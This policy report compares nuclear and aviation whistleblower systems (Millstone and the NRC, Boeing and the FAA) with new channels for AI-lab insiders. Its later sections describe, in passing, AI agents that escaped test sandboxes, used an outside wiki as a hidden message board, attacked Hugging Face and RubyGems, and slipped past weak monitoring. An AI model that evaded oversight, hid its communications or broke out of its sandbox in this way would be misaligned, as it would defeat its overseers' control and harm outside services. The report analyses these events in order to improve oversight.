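Time reports that company files showed resident inspectors and headquarters officials had known since at least 1987 that Millstone 1 moved all its fuel into the pool. The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency itself, reached a more limited conclusion, which NRC chair Shirley Ann Jackson (1995) summarised in a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman. Regional staff knew about the practice but told the inspector general they had not realised that it departed from the plant's safety report. Headquarters staff had opportunities to examine the practice but did not. The inspector general found no evidence that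 NRC staff had conspired with the company to hide anything.

The NRC had the two facts it needed, the practice and the limit, but its staff did not connect them. The practice was not secret or unusual, and the NRC considered it safe at plants whose cooling systems could handle the heat. That may be why nobody checked whether Millstone's could. Jackson told Time, "We can miss things," and said that the agency had only four inspectors for every three plants and had to concentrate on the most serious issues.

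### From the petition to the fine

On 21 August 1995 Galatis and We the People, a group that helps nuclear whistleblowers, petitioned the NRC. James Taylor, the agency's top staff official, summarised the petition for the commissioners in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (1996). The petition alleged that Northeast had knowingly violated Unit 1's licence for about 20 years and had used false statements to obtain earlier licence changes. It also asked the NRC to refuse a new change that would let the company routinely move all the fuel. According to the NRC (1999), Galatis wanted the licence suspended until 60 days after the plant complied with it.

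NRC staff approved the change on 9 November, 80 days after the petition and one day after a public meeting near the plant. They had checked the company's heat calculations, inspected its new equipment and procedures, and judged the plan acceptable. This first major decision after the petition legalized the practice, with better safeguards, and did not punish the company for having used it before.

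The inspector general was more critical in his final report, dated 21 December, which the NRC lists under the title *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate*. By then the agency had asked Northeast to explain under oath how it would obey Unit 1's licence in future, and had begun reviewing how both the company and the NRC had treated employees' concerns at Millstone. In January 1996 it put all three reactors on its Watch List of plants with serious problems.

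Unit 1 was already out of service for refuelling. The company shut down Unit 2 in February over the screens that keep debris out of its emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 in March over a valve, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Time*'s cover story came out between the two shutdowns. In July the NRC moved the plant into a category for plants that need the agency's permission to restart.

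| Reactor | Why it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Refuelling, November 1995 | Never restarted; the company closed it for good in July 1998 |
| Unit 2 | Debris screens, February 1996 | Restarted in May 1999 |
| Unit 3 | Valve, March 1996 | Restarted in July 1998 |

The NRC set conditions for restarting in two orders. The NRC records that the first, in August 1996, required an independent check of the company's repairs and corrections. The second, in October, required Northeast to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns without retaliation and to hire outsiders to supervise it. These outsiders could not have worked on Millstone before, the NRC had to approve their qualifications, and they reported to the agency and the company in parallel (NRC, 1996).

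In December 1997 the NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million. Its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) allotted almost half of this, $1 million, to the company's failure to correct problems, many of which its own staff had already identified. Some of the other violations concerned the fuel pool, including pipes that lacked the holes meant to stop water siphoning out. The violations had not harmed the public, and the NRC said the fine might have been higher if all three reactors had not been shut down for so long.

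Galatis got his final answer on 27 July 1999, almost four years after the petition. Units 2 and 3 still run and are now owned by Dominion Energy. The NRC's *Millstone Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2026) reports one finding of very low safety significance from the first quarter of 2026.

### What Galatis caused

The inspector general began his investigation after the petition arrived and examined its allegations, so Galatis can take much of the credit for the investigation. His complaints also led the NRC to survey fuel pools across the country. The NRC found that nine sites, with fifteen reactors in total, had to change their practices or their licence documents. This may be the most valuable result of his report, and it did not require a shutdown.

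*Time* published its story in March 1996, too late to have caused the Watch List decision or the inquiries of December 1995. But publicity can have an effect before publication. The magazine had been asking NRC officials for interviews, a senator was writing letters, and the inspector general had presented his findings at a public meeting. Galatis's allies had also helped bring about the story. Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness* reports that *Time*'s reporter, Eric Pooley, became convinced of Galatis's integrity at a We the People fundraiser. After the story appeared, Jackson, who told *Time* that "the ball got dropped," was under pressure to show that the agency could reform.

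Later inspections were the main reason the reactors stayed shut. The NRC reported that teams examined the emergency power and cooling systems at Unit 3 in March and May 1996 and found that some equipment and procedures did not match the plant's safety documents. The petition had also raised questions about Unit 3, but they concerned its fuel pool, according to the Federal Register (1999).

Two of the three Millstone reactors stopped because of faults the engineer had not reported, and the first was due to stop anyway, so it would be an exaggeration to say that his report closed them. His report probably brought closer inspection sooner, but Millstone was already an obvious candidate because employees there had been sending the NRC large numbers of complaints since the late 1980s.

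Those complaints may help explain why Galatis found it hard to get attention. The NRC's review group concluded that the vast majority had little safety significance, though a few proved important. It also criticised NRC staff for treating allegations as "a necessary burden" that distracted them from more important work (NRC, 1996).

### The NRC and AI regulators compared

| | NRC | AI regulators |
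|---|---|---|
| Licence | Required to run a reactor | Not required to train or release a model |
| On-site staff | Resident inspectors at each plant | None; some outside evaluators by agreement |
| Technical standards | Measurable limits for each plant | Mostly the developers' own frameworks |
| Shutdown power | Can order a shutdown itself | The European Commission can restrict a model on the market; California needs a judge |
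| Deadlines | Review board within 30 days | EU AI Office promises an answer within three months; California has no deadline |

Under the licence, the company had the burden of proof. Once the Millstone reactors were shut and could not restart without the NRC's permission, the company had to show that they were fit to run, and the agency did not have to convince a judge that they were dangerous. Showing this took the company more than two years for Unit 3 and more than three for Unit 2. OpenAI, by contrast, set its own conditions for ending its September training halt.

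**On-site staff** are less of a safeguard than they seem. Millstone's resident inspectors could see the fuel going into the pool but missed the violation because they did not know what was in the safety report. A government inspector inside OpenAI would similarly have to know what the company had promised as well as what its agents were doing, but could at least have read the logs in May and June without a subpoena.

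Galatis could appeal to technical standards, so his supervisors could not dismiss his argument for long. Both he and the consultants could compare 23 million with 8 million. An AI employee who thinks that a model is too good at hacking, or that the company monitors its tests poorly, usually has no agreed number to cite. The developer's framework may include one, but the developer wrote the framework and can change it.

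The power to shut down a reactor mattered at Millstone mainly as a threat. The NRC told Northeast that it might suspend, modify or revoke Unit 1's licence, but the company stopped the reactors itself. Such a threat is weaker when the company knows that officials would first have to win in court, as they would in California.

**The NRC's deadlines** come from an internal directive, so they resemble the AI Office's promises more than a legal duty. They are also too slow for AI. The 180-day goal is nearly three times the median 65-day gap between one developer's flagship models. About 44 months passed between Galatis's discovery and the licence change, long enough for a developer at that pace to release about twenty models.

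The comparison fails because the technologies differ. A reactor's design stays largely the same for decades, inspectors can check the plant against its drawings, and engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate how hot a spent fuel pool will get. No drawings show what a large AI model will do, so even its developer has to find out by testing it. A licence that described one model in detail could be out of date after the next round of training. Unlike a reactor, which stays in one place, a model can be downloaded, and no regulator can then recall its weights.

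The computers around a model are much easier to understand. An inspector who doesn't know how a model works can still test whether its sandbox lets an agent reach the internet. Regulators could set measurable rules for test environments, covering internet access, how long companies keep logs and how quickly someone must respond to an alert. They could also copy the NRC's survey of fuel pools and ask every developer about a fault that one insider had reported. The break-ins by Meta's and Anthropic's models happened because tests were mistakenly left connected to the internet. If a rule prohibited this, an employee who saw an agent get out could report a violation without having to prove that a catastrophe might follow.

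## Boeing employees' complaints to the Federal Aviation Administration

American aviation has the measurable rules that AI lacks. Every aircraft must match a design that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved, and the agency can ground a fleet without asking a judge. It also runs a programme for employees to report companies that break the rules. Boeing employees used it for years to complain about missing parts and skipped inspections. The FAA confirmed some of their complaints and asked Boeing to correct the problems. It acted far more forcefully after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024.

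### One complaint, two agencies

The programme is called AIR21, after the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century, a law from 2000. The FAA says it covers employees of American airlines, of aircraft and component manufacturers, and of their contractors. When an employee complains that the company punished them for raising a safety problem, the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) examines the retaliation claim and the FAA examines the safety claim.

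| | Retaliation claim | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines it | OSHA | The FAA's whistleblower office and technical divisions |
| Deadline for the employee | 90 days after the retaliation | None in AIR21 |
| Deadline for the agency | 60 days to hear the employer's response | None in AIR21 |
| Possible result | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | Corrective action, a fine or an order about the aircraft |

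The deadlines come from procedures published by OSHA (2003). The employee need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report, as the National Law Review explains. But the FAA warns employees that this protection starts only after a company has retaliated. Since 2024, the FAA has also been able to fine companies for retaliation, according to Whistleblower Network News.

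The FAA does not tell the company who complained, and its inspectors do not reveal that a whistleblower prompted their visit. However, AIR21 complaints cannot be anonymous. Anyone who also wants to withhold their name from the FAA must use its general hotline, according to the FAA's *How to File an AIR21 Whistleblower Complaint*.

The FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2021) says that the whistleblower office, part of the agency's Office of Audit and Evaluation, sends most industry complaints to a technical division, which investigates and reports back. Complaints about factories go to the Aircraft Certification Service, which also approves designs and supervises manufacturers. Its engineers can understand a technical claim, but they may have to decide whether their own division missed a problem.

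### How many complaints lead to a violation

In fiscal year 2022 the office received 154 safety disclosures, including some from the FAA's own employees, according to the FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2023). It referred 70 for investigation and 35 to the hotline, and decided that the other 49 needed no further investigation. When the report went to Congress in January 2023, the 70 investigations stood as follows:

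| Result | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Violation | 15 |
| No violation | 22 |
| Handled through a company's voluntary disclosure programme | 1 |
| Still open or under review | 32 |

The FAA had therefore found a violation in about 10% of all disclosures, but in 41% of those it had investigated and decided.

Malone, in *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, reports a Seattle Times analysis of 728 safety complaints since 2020. The FAA dismissed nearly four in ten before the fact-finding stage and found violations in 8.5%, about 62. The agency disputes parts of the analysis and says it investigates more complaints than the newspaper reported, according to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*. The 8.5% may be too low if it counts open cases as cases without violations.

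The NRC's rate of about 22% for reactors is not directly comparable because the NRC counts each concern in an allegation separately. AIR21 complaints also include employment disputes. Several of the 2022 complaints came from pilots and cabin crew who said their airline had dismissed them for calling in fatigued. The FAA might find no safety violation in such a case even if the airline had treated the employee unfairly.

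Critics have also questioned the office's independence. In December 2020, a Senate committee reported that the office did not necessarily conduct independent or impartial investigations. Tom Devine, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers for decades, told Malone that he advises people to avoid the office "because it's a trap". He objects that the head of the FAA has the final say over its investigations. The FAA responds that the law bars its head from blocking an investigation, and that the office has adopted the professional standards that federal inspectors general must follow.

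As of June 2026, the newest whistleblower report on the FAA's list, *Reports to Congress*, covered fiscal year 2023, so the public record stops before the 2024 accident.

### John Barnett and the missing parts

John Barnett was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory where Boeing assembles the 787, a long-haul jet. From 2015 he was responsible for a locked storage area for parts that did not meet specifications. He alleged that managers gave production staff keys to it, that scrap parts painted red turned up on the production line, and that his superiors told him to falsify records of missing parts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024) describes his case.

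According to *Barnett v. Boeing 2021 AIR 00007 First Amended Complaint* (2024), Barnett filed his retaliation complaint on 16 January 2017 and his safety complaint three days later. FAA staff interviewed people who worked in the parts area and reviewed Boeing's procedures and records. On 21 March, 61 days after the safety complaint, the FAA concluded that Boeing's staff had not followed the approved process and had lost 53 parts.

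The FAA took that number from Boeing's own investigation, and Boeing still had 176 records to check. The conclusion the subcommittee quotes leaves open whether any of the lost parts had ended up in an aircraft, which was Barnett's worry. Boeing told Fortune (2024) that it had addressed the problems he raised and that its engineers had found no effect on safety.

Barnett's retaliation claim took far longer. OSHA rejected it in 2020, according to Boeing, and he continued the case before a Labor Department judge. He died by suicide in March 2024, on the morning he was due to testify for a third day. His family settled a wrongful-death lawsuit against Boeing in May 2025, according to Constantine Cannon's *Boeing Whistleblower’s Family Settles Wrongful Death Lawsuit Against the Jet Company* (2025). The federal AI whistleblower bill would let a claimant go to court after 180 days without a decision,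 which AIR21 does not allow.

Another Boeing case shows how narrow an FAA investigation can be. In 2016 the agency substantiated Boeing employee Bickeboeller's allegations about an Italian supplier, and Boeing agreed to corrective actions. The FAA did not examine the other suppliers, according to The Daily Herald. Bickeboeller later filed a new complaint about violations that the FAA had first identified in 2008. The NRC's survey of fuel pools after the Millstone complaint was much broader.

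### Sam Salehpour and the gaps in the 787

Boeing builds the 787's body in large carbon-composite sections and fills small gaps between them with thin pieces called shims. A gap that is too wide can put extra stress on the joint and may weaken it over many flights. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, said he saw the company take shortcuts with these joints in 2021. His lawyers wrote to the head of the FAA on 19 January 2024, according to Aviación al Día (2024).

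Salehpour told senators that Boeing's inspection records for 29 aircraft showed gaps larger than the specification allowed in 98.7% of cases, according to Fortune (2024). The figure probably refers to individual gaps, since 98.7% of 29 is not a whole number. He also said that Boeing moved him to another programme because of his warnings.

Boeing called the claims "inaccurate". It said it had put a 787 airframe through 165,000 simulated flights without finding fatigue, according to Koenig (2024), in *Boeing fights off fresh whistleblower allegations*. The company acknowledged the gaps in nearly 1,000 aircraft already flying, according to The Chronicle, but said that tests overseen by the FAA had shown no safety risk.

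The FAA already knew about the problem. In 2019 it had required Boeing to assess its use of shims across the whole production system. According to *Statement of Michael Whitaker* (Whitaker, 2024), the Senate testimony of the FAA's head at the time, the agency later ordered repeated inspections of aircraft in service. Whitaker testified that the joints were much stronger than the rules required and posed no immediate danger. Salehpour was therefore partly disputing a conclusion the FAA had already reached.

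The FAA opened an investigation in March 2024 and met Salehpour on 5 April, 77 days after the letter, according to WSB-TV. In December an FAA investigator told Salehpour's lawyer, Debra Katz, that the final report was finished. She understood from the conversation that the FAA had substantiated many of his concerns. The FAA had still not published the report by June 2025, according to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*, so outsiders could not check her account.

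In August 2026 the FAA ordered repeated inspections of another 787 joint, where the wings meet the fuselage, because gaps there can cause fatigue cracks. The order followed an investigation by Boeing, according to *FAA Orders Repeat Wing Inspections on Boeing 787s Over a Manufacturing Defect* (de Vries, 2026). The order shows that shim gaps on this aircraft can matter years after delivery, though it does not prove Salehpour right about the fuselage joints.

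### The 737 MAX 9 grounding

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed. The next day, the FAA grounded every MAX 9 with that kind of plug. On 24 January, the FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service after a thorough inspection, according to Michigan Public (2024). It also capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing had made up to 52 a month in 2018.

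An apparent insider, writing anonymously on an aviation website, said Boeing's records showed that the accident happened because workers had not properly reinstalled the plug's bolts. But according to Fortune (2024), Boeing had not documented who opened the plug, and nobody ever found the bolts.

The FAA also sent about 35 people to audit Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, and the factory of its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. In six weeks they recorded 97 alleged breaches by Boeing and 21 by Spirit, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). One mechanic was checking a gap with a one-inch piece of ruler that he kept in his wallet. He had done this for at least three years, and said that the mechanics had asked for a proper tool without success.

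Several findings resembled employees' complaints. At Renton, the auditors found that Boeing did not properly control scrap parts after they left the secure area. Barnett had reported a similar problem in South Carolina seven years earlier.

Senator Maria Cantwell complained in a letter distributed by Publicnow (2024) that the FAA's 298 audits of Boeing and Spirit in the previous two years had led to no enforcement actions. She asked whether the agency had accepted corrections that did not fix the underlying faults.

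### The rise in complaints

From 5 January to the end of May 2024, the FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). The daily rate was about 28 times that of 2023. Reports through Speak Up, Boeing's internal system, rose by 500% in early 2024, according to Fox Business's *Boeing employees' safety, quality concerns surge dramatically in wake of incidents*.

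Many of the problems that Boeing employees reported after the accident had probably existed in 2023, when the FAA heard from only 11 people. The 28-fold increase in reports does not mean that the factories suddenly became that much more dangerous. Boeing had asked its staff to report concerns after the accident, and employees may have thought that officials were more likely to listen. A regulator that treats a year with few reports as a sign of safety could be badly wrong.

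Some employees had reason to hesitate to complain even after the accident. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the board investigating it, cited two workers who said Boeing had moved them to places they called "Boeing prison" and "a cage".

In 2023 Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at Renton, used Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting program, to report that managers had ordered staff to delete records of defective parts. He says the report reached the managers he was complaining about. Boeing investigated his claims twice, found no evidence that defective parts had gone into aircraft, and said that none of his concerns affected safety.

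Reporting internally worked better for an employee who noticed in 2024 that colleagues might have skipped required tests where the 787's wings join its body. Boeing told the FAA in April, and the agency had announced an investigation by 6 May (Michigan Public, 2024). Rogelberg (2024), in *Boeing changes its tune on whistleblowers after retaliation allegations and deaths*, reports that Boeing promised to "celebrate" the employee. The FAA's task was easier than in Salehpour's case because the company had already admitted a possible violation.

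### Boeing staff who work for the FAA

Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA delegates some of its certification work to selected Boeing employees, who check designs and approve some of them. Boeing pays these employees, and the FAA supervises them. The system gives the agency access to engineers who know each aircraft in detail, and replacing them all with civil servants would be expensive.

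These employees have to tell their own company when its work is not good enough. In April 2024 their union alleged that Boeing had retaliated against engineers who oversaw design work for the FAA (Gates, 2024, *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says*). The FAA's 2022 case list includes a similar complaint from someone with delegated authority at an unnamed manufacturer. The person reported interference in November 2021, and the investigation was still open when the list went to Congress 14 months later.

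Delegation covers the approval of aircraft, and the FAA remains responsible for investigating complaints. But an agency that leaves much of the detailed engineering to a manufacturer will often need the manufacturer's help to check a complaint about that work. In Barnett's case, the FAA used Boeing's count of the missing parts. In Salehpour's, much of the reassuring evidence came from tests that Boeing had run under FAA supervision. This evidence may be sound, but the employee who complained has little reason to trust it.

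The FAA can take delegated work back. After the earlier problems with the 787, it stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates that each new aircraft needs before it can fly, and had its own inspectors issue them instead. AI regulators that rely on a developer for access to its models have no comparable fallback.

### Why the accident got a faster response

The FAA had the expertise to understand the complaints and the power to ground aircraft, so its slower response to them must have other causes. One is the amount of proof a grounding requires. A hole in the side of an aircraft showed that the design or the assembly was unsafe, and other aircraft had the same plug. Barnett could show that parts were missing from a storage area, and Salehpour could point to gaps in joints that the FAA already considered strong enough. Grounding the 787 on that evidence would have been hard to justify.

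The production cap is harder to explain this way. The FAA imposed it because of faults in Boeing's quality system, and it had been writing to Boeing about such faults for years. In 2016 it objected to a policy that let production workers accept certain tests without the authority. It sent three more letters about inspections and unapproved procedures in November 2017, and another in 2021. Boeing promised corrections, and the FAA later told Senate staff that the company had resolved the 2021 findings. But an FAA official, Bryan Kilgroe, told the accident hearing that he lay awake wondering why it was "so difficult to sustain a corrective action".

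Before January 2024, the FAA could have tried a milder measure than a grounding, such as a production cap, and incentives may explain why it did not. A cap costs the manufacturer money and delays airlines' deliveries, so officials who impose one because of an employee's letter will have to defend it. After an accident, by contrast, Congress asks them why they did not act sooner. In a letter, Grassley (2024) quotes a finding that FAA managers were often "reluctant" to listen to their own inspectors and support enforcement. This is only indirect evidence that incentives played a part, because it does not show that anyone shelved a complaint to please Boeing.

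The 787 is a counterexample. Deliveries stopped for nearly a year between 2021 and 2022 because of manufacturing faults that included the gaps, even though no 787 had crashed. The FAA could be strict before an accident, at least when inspectors could measure a fault against a written limit.

The FAA's dependence on Boeing probably mattered too. The agency usually gave the company one to two weeks' notice of an audit. Mohawk alleges that before an inspection in June 2023, Boeing moved most of about 60 improperly stored parts out of sight. For the audit after the accident, the FAA gave about 48 hours' notice and sent a large team. The 97 alleged breaches suggest that the FAA could find problems when it sent enough staff, but auditors also search harder after an accident, so the size of the team may not fully explain the findings.

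Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, accepted much of this criticism in June 2024. He said the agency had been "too hands-off, too focused on paperwork audits", according to FlightGlobal. By then the FAA had three dozen inspectors at Boeing's facilities. A former director of the FAA's whistleblower office told Roll Call (2024) that this was "exponentially more" than usual, and that the earlier inspectors had not been there to do in-depth checks.

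The threshold therefore best explains why no complaint led to a grounding, and incentives and dependence help explain why the FAA did so little else. AI regulators could face both problems. Like Barnett, the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring described a weak process before it had visibly hurt anyone. If they had complained on 1 April and a regulator had taken 61 days, as the FAA did with Barnett, it would have reached a finding on 1 June, five weeks before the agents escaped on 8 July. But a finding like the one in Barnett's case would only have led OpenAI to promise improvements, and to prevent the attack, someone would have had to check those improvements before the next test.

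An AI regulator could have a power like the FAA's to cap production. If a developer's monitoring was inadequate, officials could limit how many tests it ran without safeguards until the monitoring worked. They would have to prove a fault in the process, which is easier than proving that a model will cause a disaster. The FAA's record suggests that officials might still hesitate to use this power, so the law could require them to act when a fault returned after the developer had promised to fix it.

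Such a rule would give companies a reason to record fewer faults. In 2019, Boeing was cutting inspections because, it said, it had few defects. Its machinists' union said the company had pressed inspectors to have mechanics fix problems without writing them down.

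## Whether formal channels give warning or only reassurance

Supporters of the channels for AI insiders in California and the EU think they bring officials warnings that would not otherwise arrive, while critics think they mostly reassure people that someone is dealing with the problem. These channels are only about a year old, but the same dispute applies to an older federal programme, which Boeing's employees had for reporting safety faults for more than twenty years before a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9. A supporter would point out that the FAA confirmed some of their complaints, and a critic would reply that the accident happened anyway.

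### The case for channels that few people use

A channel can change a company's behaviour without receiving a single report. Managers who want to hide a bad test result have to think about everyone who saw it. Suppose 20 people know, and each has a 5% chance of telling an agency (invented numbers). If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tells is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A cautious manager might expect the result to come out eventually and deal with the danger rather than hide it, in which case nobody outside the company would know that the channel had worked.

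Reports that do arrive can lead investigators to a particular alert or e-mail, and they create a record of what people inside the company knew. The public learned of the two OpenAI employees' warnings because reporters saw the messages. If California's attorney general had held dated copies since the spring, OpenAI would have struggled to argue later that nobody had foreseen the problem. Legal commentators writing for the Institute for Law & AI argue that whistleblower protections help enforce the law and "facilitate government access to vital information about risks", with little burden on developers.

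Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, expect the law's largest effect to be on the government. An office that receives reports about bioweapons and escaped models has to learn what those reports mean, and the attorney general's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. They add that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. Even Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

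### The case that channels mainly reassure

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed whom it protects. Ganz and Koch similarly object that legislators removed outside evaluators from the bill at the last minute. A developer can therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to stop a testing organisation from warning a regulator.

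A report that reaches the right office may still not lead to action. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken a law, and the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change. The penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is $10,000 per violation, an amount OpenAI took in about every twelve seconds in the second quarter of 2026.

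Weak enforcement also weakens deterrence. In the example above, the manager faced a 64% chance that someone would report the test result. If that report had an 11% chance of leading to an order, as in the invented figures at the start, the overall chance of an order would be only about 7%, and a manager who understood this might take the risk.

A channel that achieves little could do harm. Companies can answer criticism by pointing to it, as OpenAI's spokesman did when he cited the company's internal channels in response to the Times story. Lawmakers who voted for SB 53 can say they have acted, although the law lacks the ban on dangerous releases that was in the bill Governor Newsom vetoed a year earlier. And because the law protects reports to officials but not to the press, an employee who might have called a newspaper may instead send California a confidential letter, which the state does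 not have to answer.

### Which observations would settle the dispute

| Observation | If channels give warning | If they only reassure | Public record for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | The number rises after officials visibly act on one | Few reports, or many that nobody answers | No known count |
| Reports substantiated | Officials confirm a steady share | Officials rarely check | No known count |
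| Action before harm | At least occasionally | Almost never | No known case |
| Companies changing course | Sometimes soon after a report | Only after an accident or publicity | OpenAI paused work after the attack |
| Disclosure of incidents | Companies disclose early | Outsiders often find out first | Outsiders revealed at least three first |

The number of reports alone is weak evidence. A low number could mean that companies are behaving well, or that employees do not trust the agency, as the FAA's 11 reports about Boeing in 2023 show.

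Public disclosure is a better test of deterrence because it can be checked without confidential files. SB 53's whistleblower protections were in force in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had not yet told the public that its agents had used an outside wiki as a message board. The company had reportedly known for months (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*), although another account says weeks. Either way, the possibility of a whistleblower did not lead to early disclosure. But the incident injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it in California and little legal reason to fear an employee who did. The failure may be due more to the law's narrow scope than to the idea of a reporting channel.

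OpenAI's response to the two employees' e-mails is the clearest known case of a company not changing course after an internal warning. The employees complained about monitoring, and later events suggest they had found an important weakness. Constantin reports that OpenAI had built new monitors by the end of October, and that they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when the company replayed the attack on Hugging Face. This result probably overstates how well the monitors work, because engineers who build a monitor after an attack will make sure it catches that attack. Still, better monitoring in the spring might have limited the damage. The episode shows that insiders can know something useful, but it doesn't show how an agency would handle such a report, because the employees wrote to their managers.

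No public account describes a confidential report to a regulator changing what an AI developer did. The introduction to the California Attorney General's complaint relies on OpenAI's statements and admissions, and on a public warning by current and former employees. It doesn't mention a confidential report, but lawyers who had one would have good reason to leave it out.

### Successful reports that stay secret

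The public hears about failed warnings more often than successful ones. An employee whose managers ignore a warning may go to a newspaper, as the two at OpenAI eventually did. Someone whose report succeeds has a job to protect and no reason to talk. The agency keeps the file confidential, and the company is unlikely to announce that it changed a test because of a regulator's question.

How much the silence of 2026 counts against the channels depends on how often a success would become public. Suppose that a working channel would have produced three successes in the year and a useless one none, and that an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely. If each success has a 10% chance of becoming public, the observer would hear of none with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, even if the channel worked. The probability that it works then falls only slightly:

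0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 1) ≈ 42%

If half of all successes became public, the same lack of known successes would reduce the probability to about 11%. Nobody knows the real share, so critics cannot treat that lack as proof of failure, and supporters cannot count unseen successes as evidence.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees decide whether to report partly by watching what happens to colleagues. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

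OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. In a memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

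Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company has not disclosed its specific reasons for the firings. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, METR's partner in reviewing the attack. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

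The researchers deny misconduct. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not believe they ever went beyond their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's e-mail, which she had needed for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

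Neither side has published conclusive evidence. Wang's account supports OpenAI's claim that the dispute was about more than METR, but not its claim that she deserved dismissal. The disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with the ordinary caution of people whose jobs involve discussing security.

The dismissals did not test SB 53, since as far as is publicly known, none of the three had approached a regulator. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, says California law does not protect disclosures to private third parties, and he thinks it probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Employees who followed this closely might conclude that the attorney general is now the safest person to tell, in which case the dismissals could lead to more formal reports.

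Employees seem more likely to stay silent. Korbak and his colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". People who saw a colleague lose his job over contacts he considered part of the job may not trust a legal distinction between talking to METR and talking to the attorney general, particularly if they think the company might examine their phones.

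Confidence in officials was low even before the dismissals. Ganz and Koch cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier developer was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not say how many people responded. The survey came from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. People who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

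The twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to oversight bodies. They sent eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They could not compel a reply because their party was in the minority, but from January it will control the House committees, which can issue subpoenas.

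### Jacob Coxon's public resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). The next day Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. By 10 September the Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna had asked for a special session of the House (Reuters, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026).

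Coxon had a senator promising legislation in one day, and no formal report is known to have had any comparable effect.

However, this compares an unusually successful public warning with reports that are secret by design. Other researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety and said so publicly, and Reuters notes that lawmakers reacted more broadly to Coxon than to earlier warnings from staff. He also spoke less than two months after the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who resigned with the same message a year earlier might have received very little attention.

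Coxon's effect on policy is also uncertain. The Senate bill that drew the most notice was already under way in late July, when its co-sponsor John Thune told Reuters he had been working on it "for quite a while". The closest a company came to changing course was on 12 September, when Altman promised to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to OpenAI. But researchers had revealed the agents' attack on RubyGems the day before, and Anthropic had already made a similar promise. In October, Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to withdraw from its commitment.

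Coxon avoided formal channels, so they did not draw his warning away from a better audience. He lost nothing by avoiding them, because his warning was too general for an agency to investigate.

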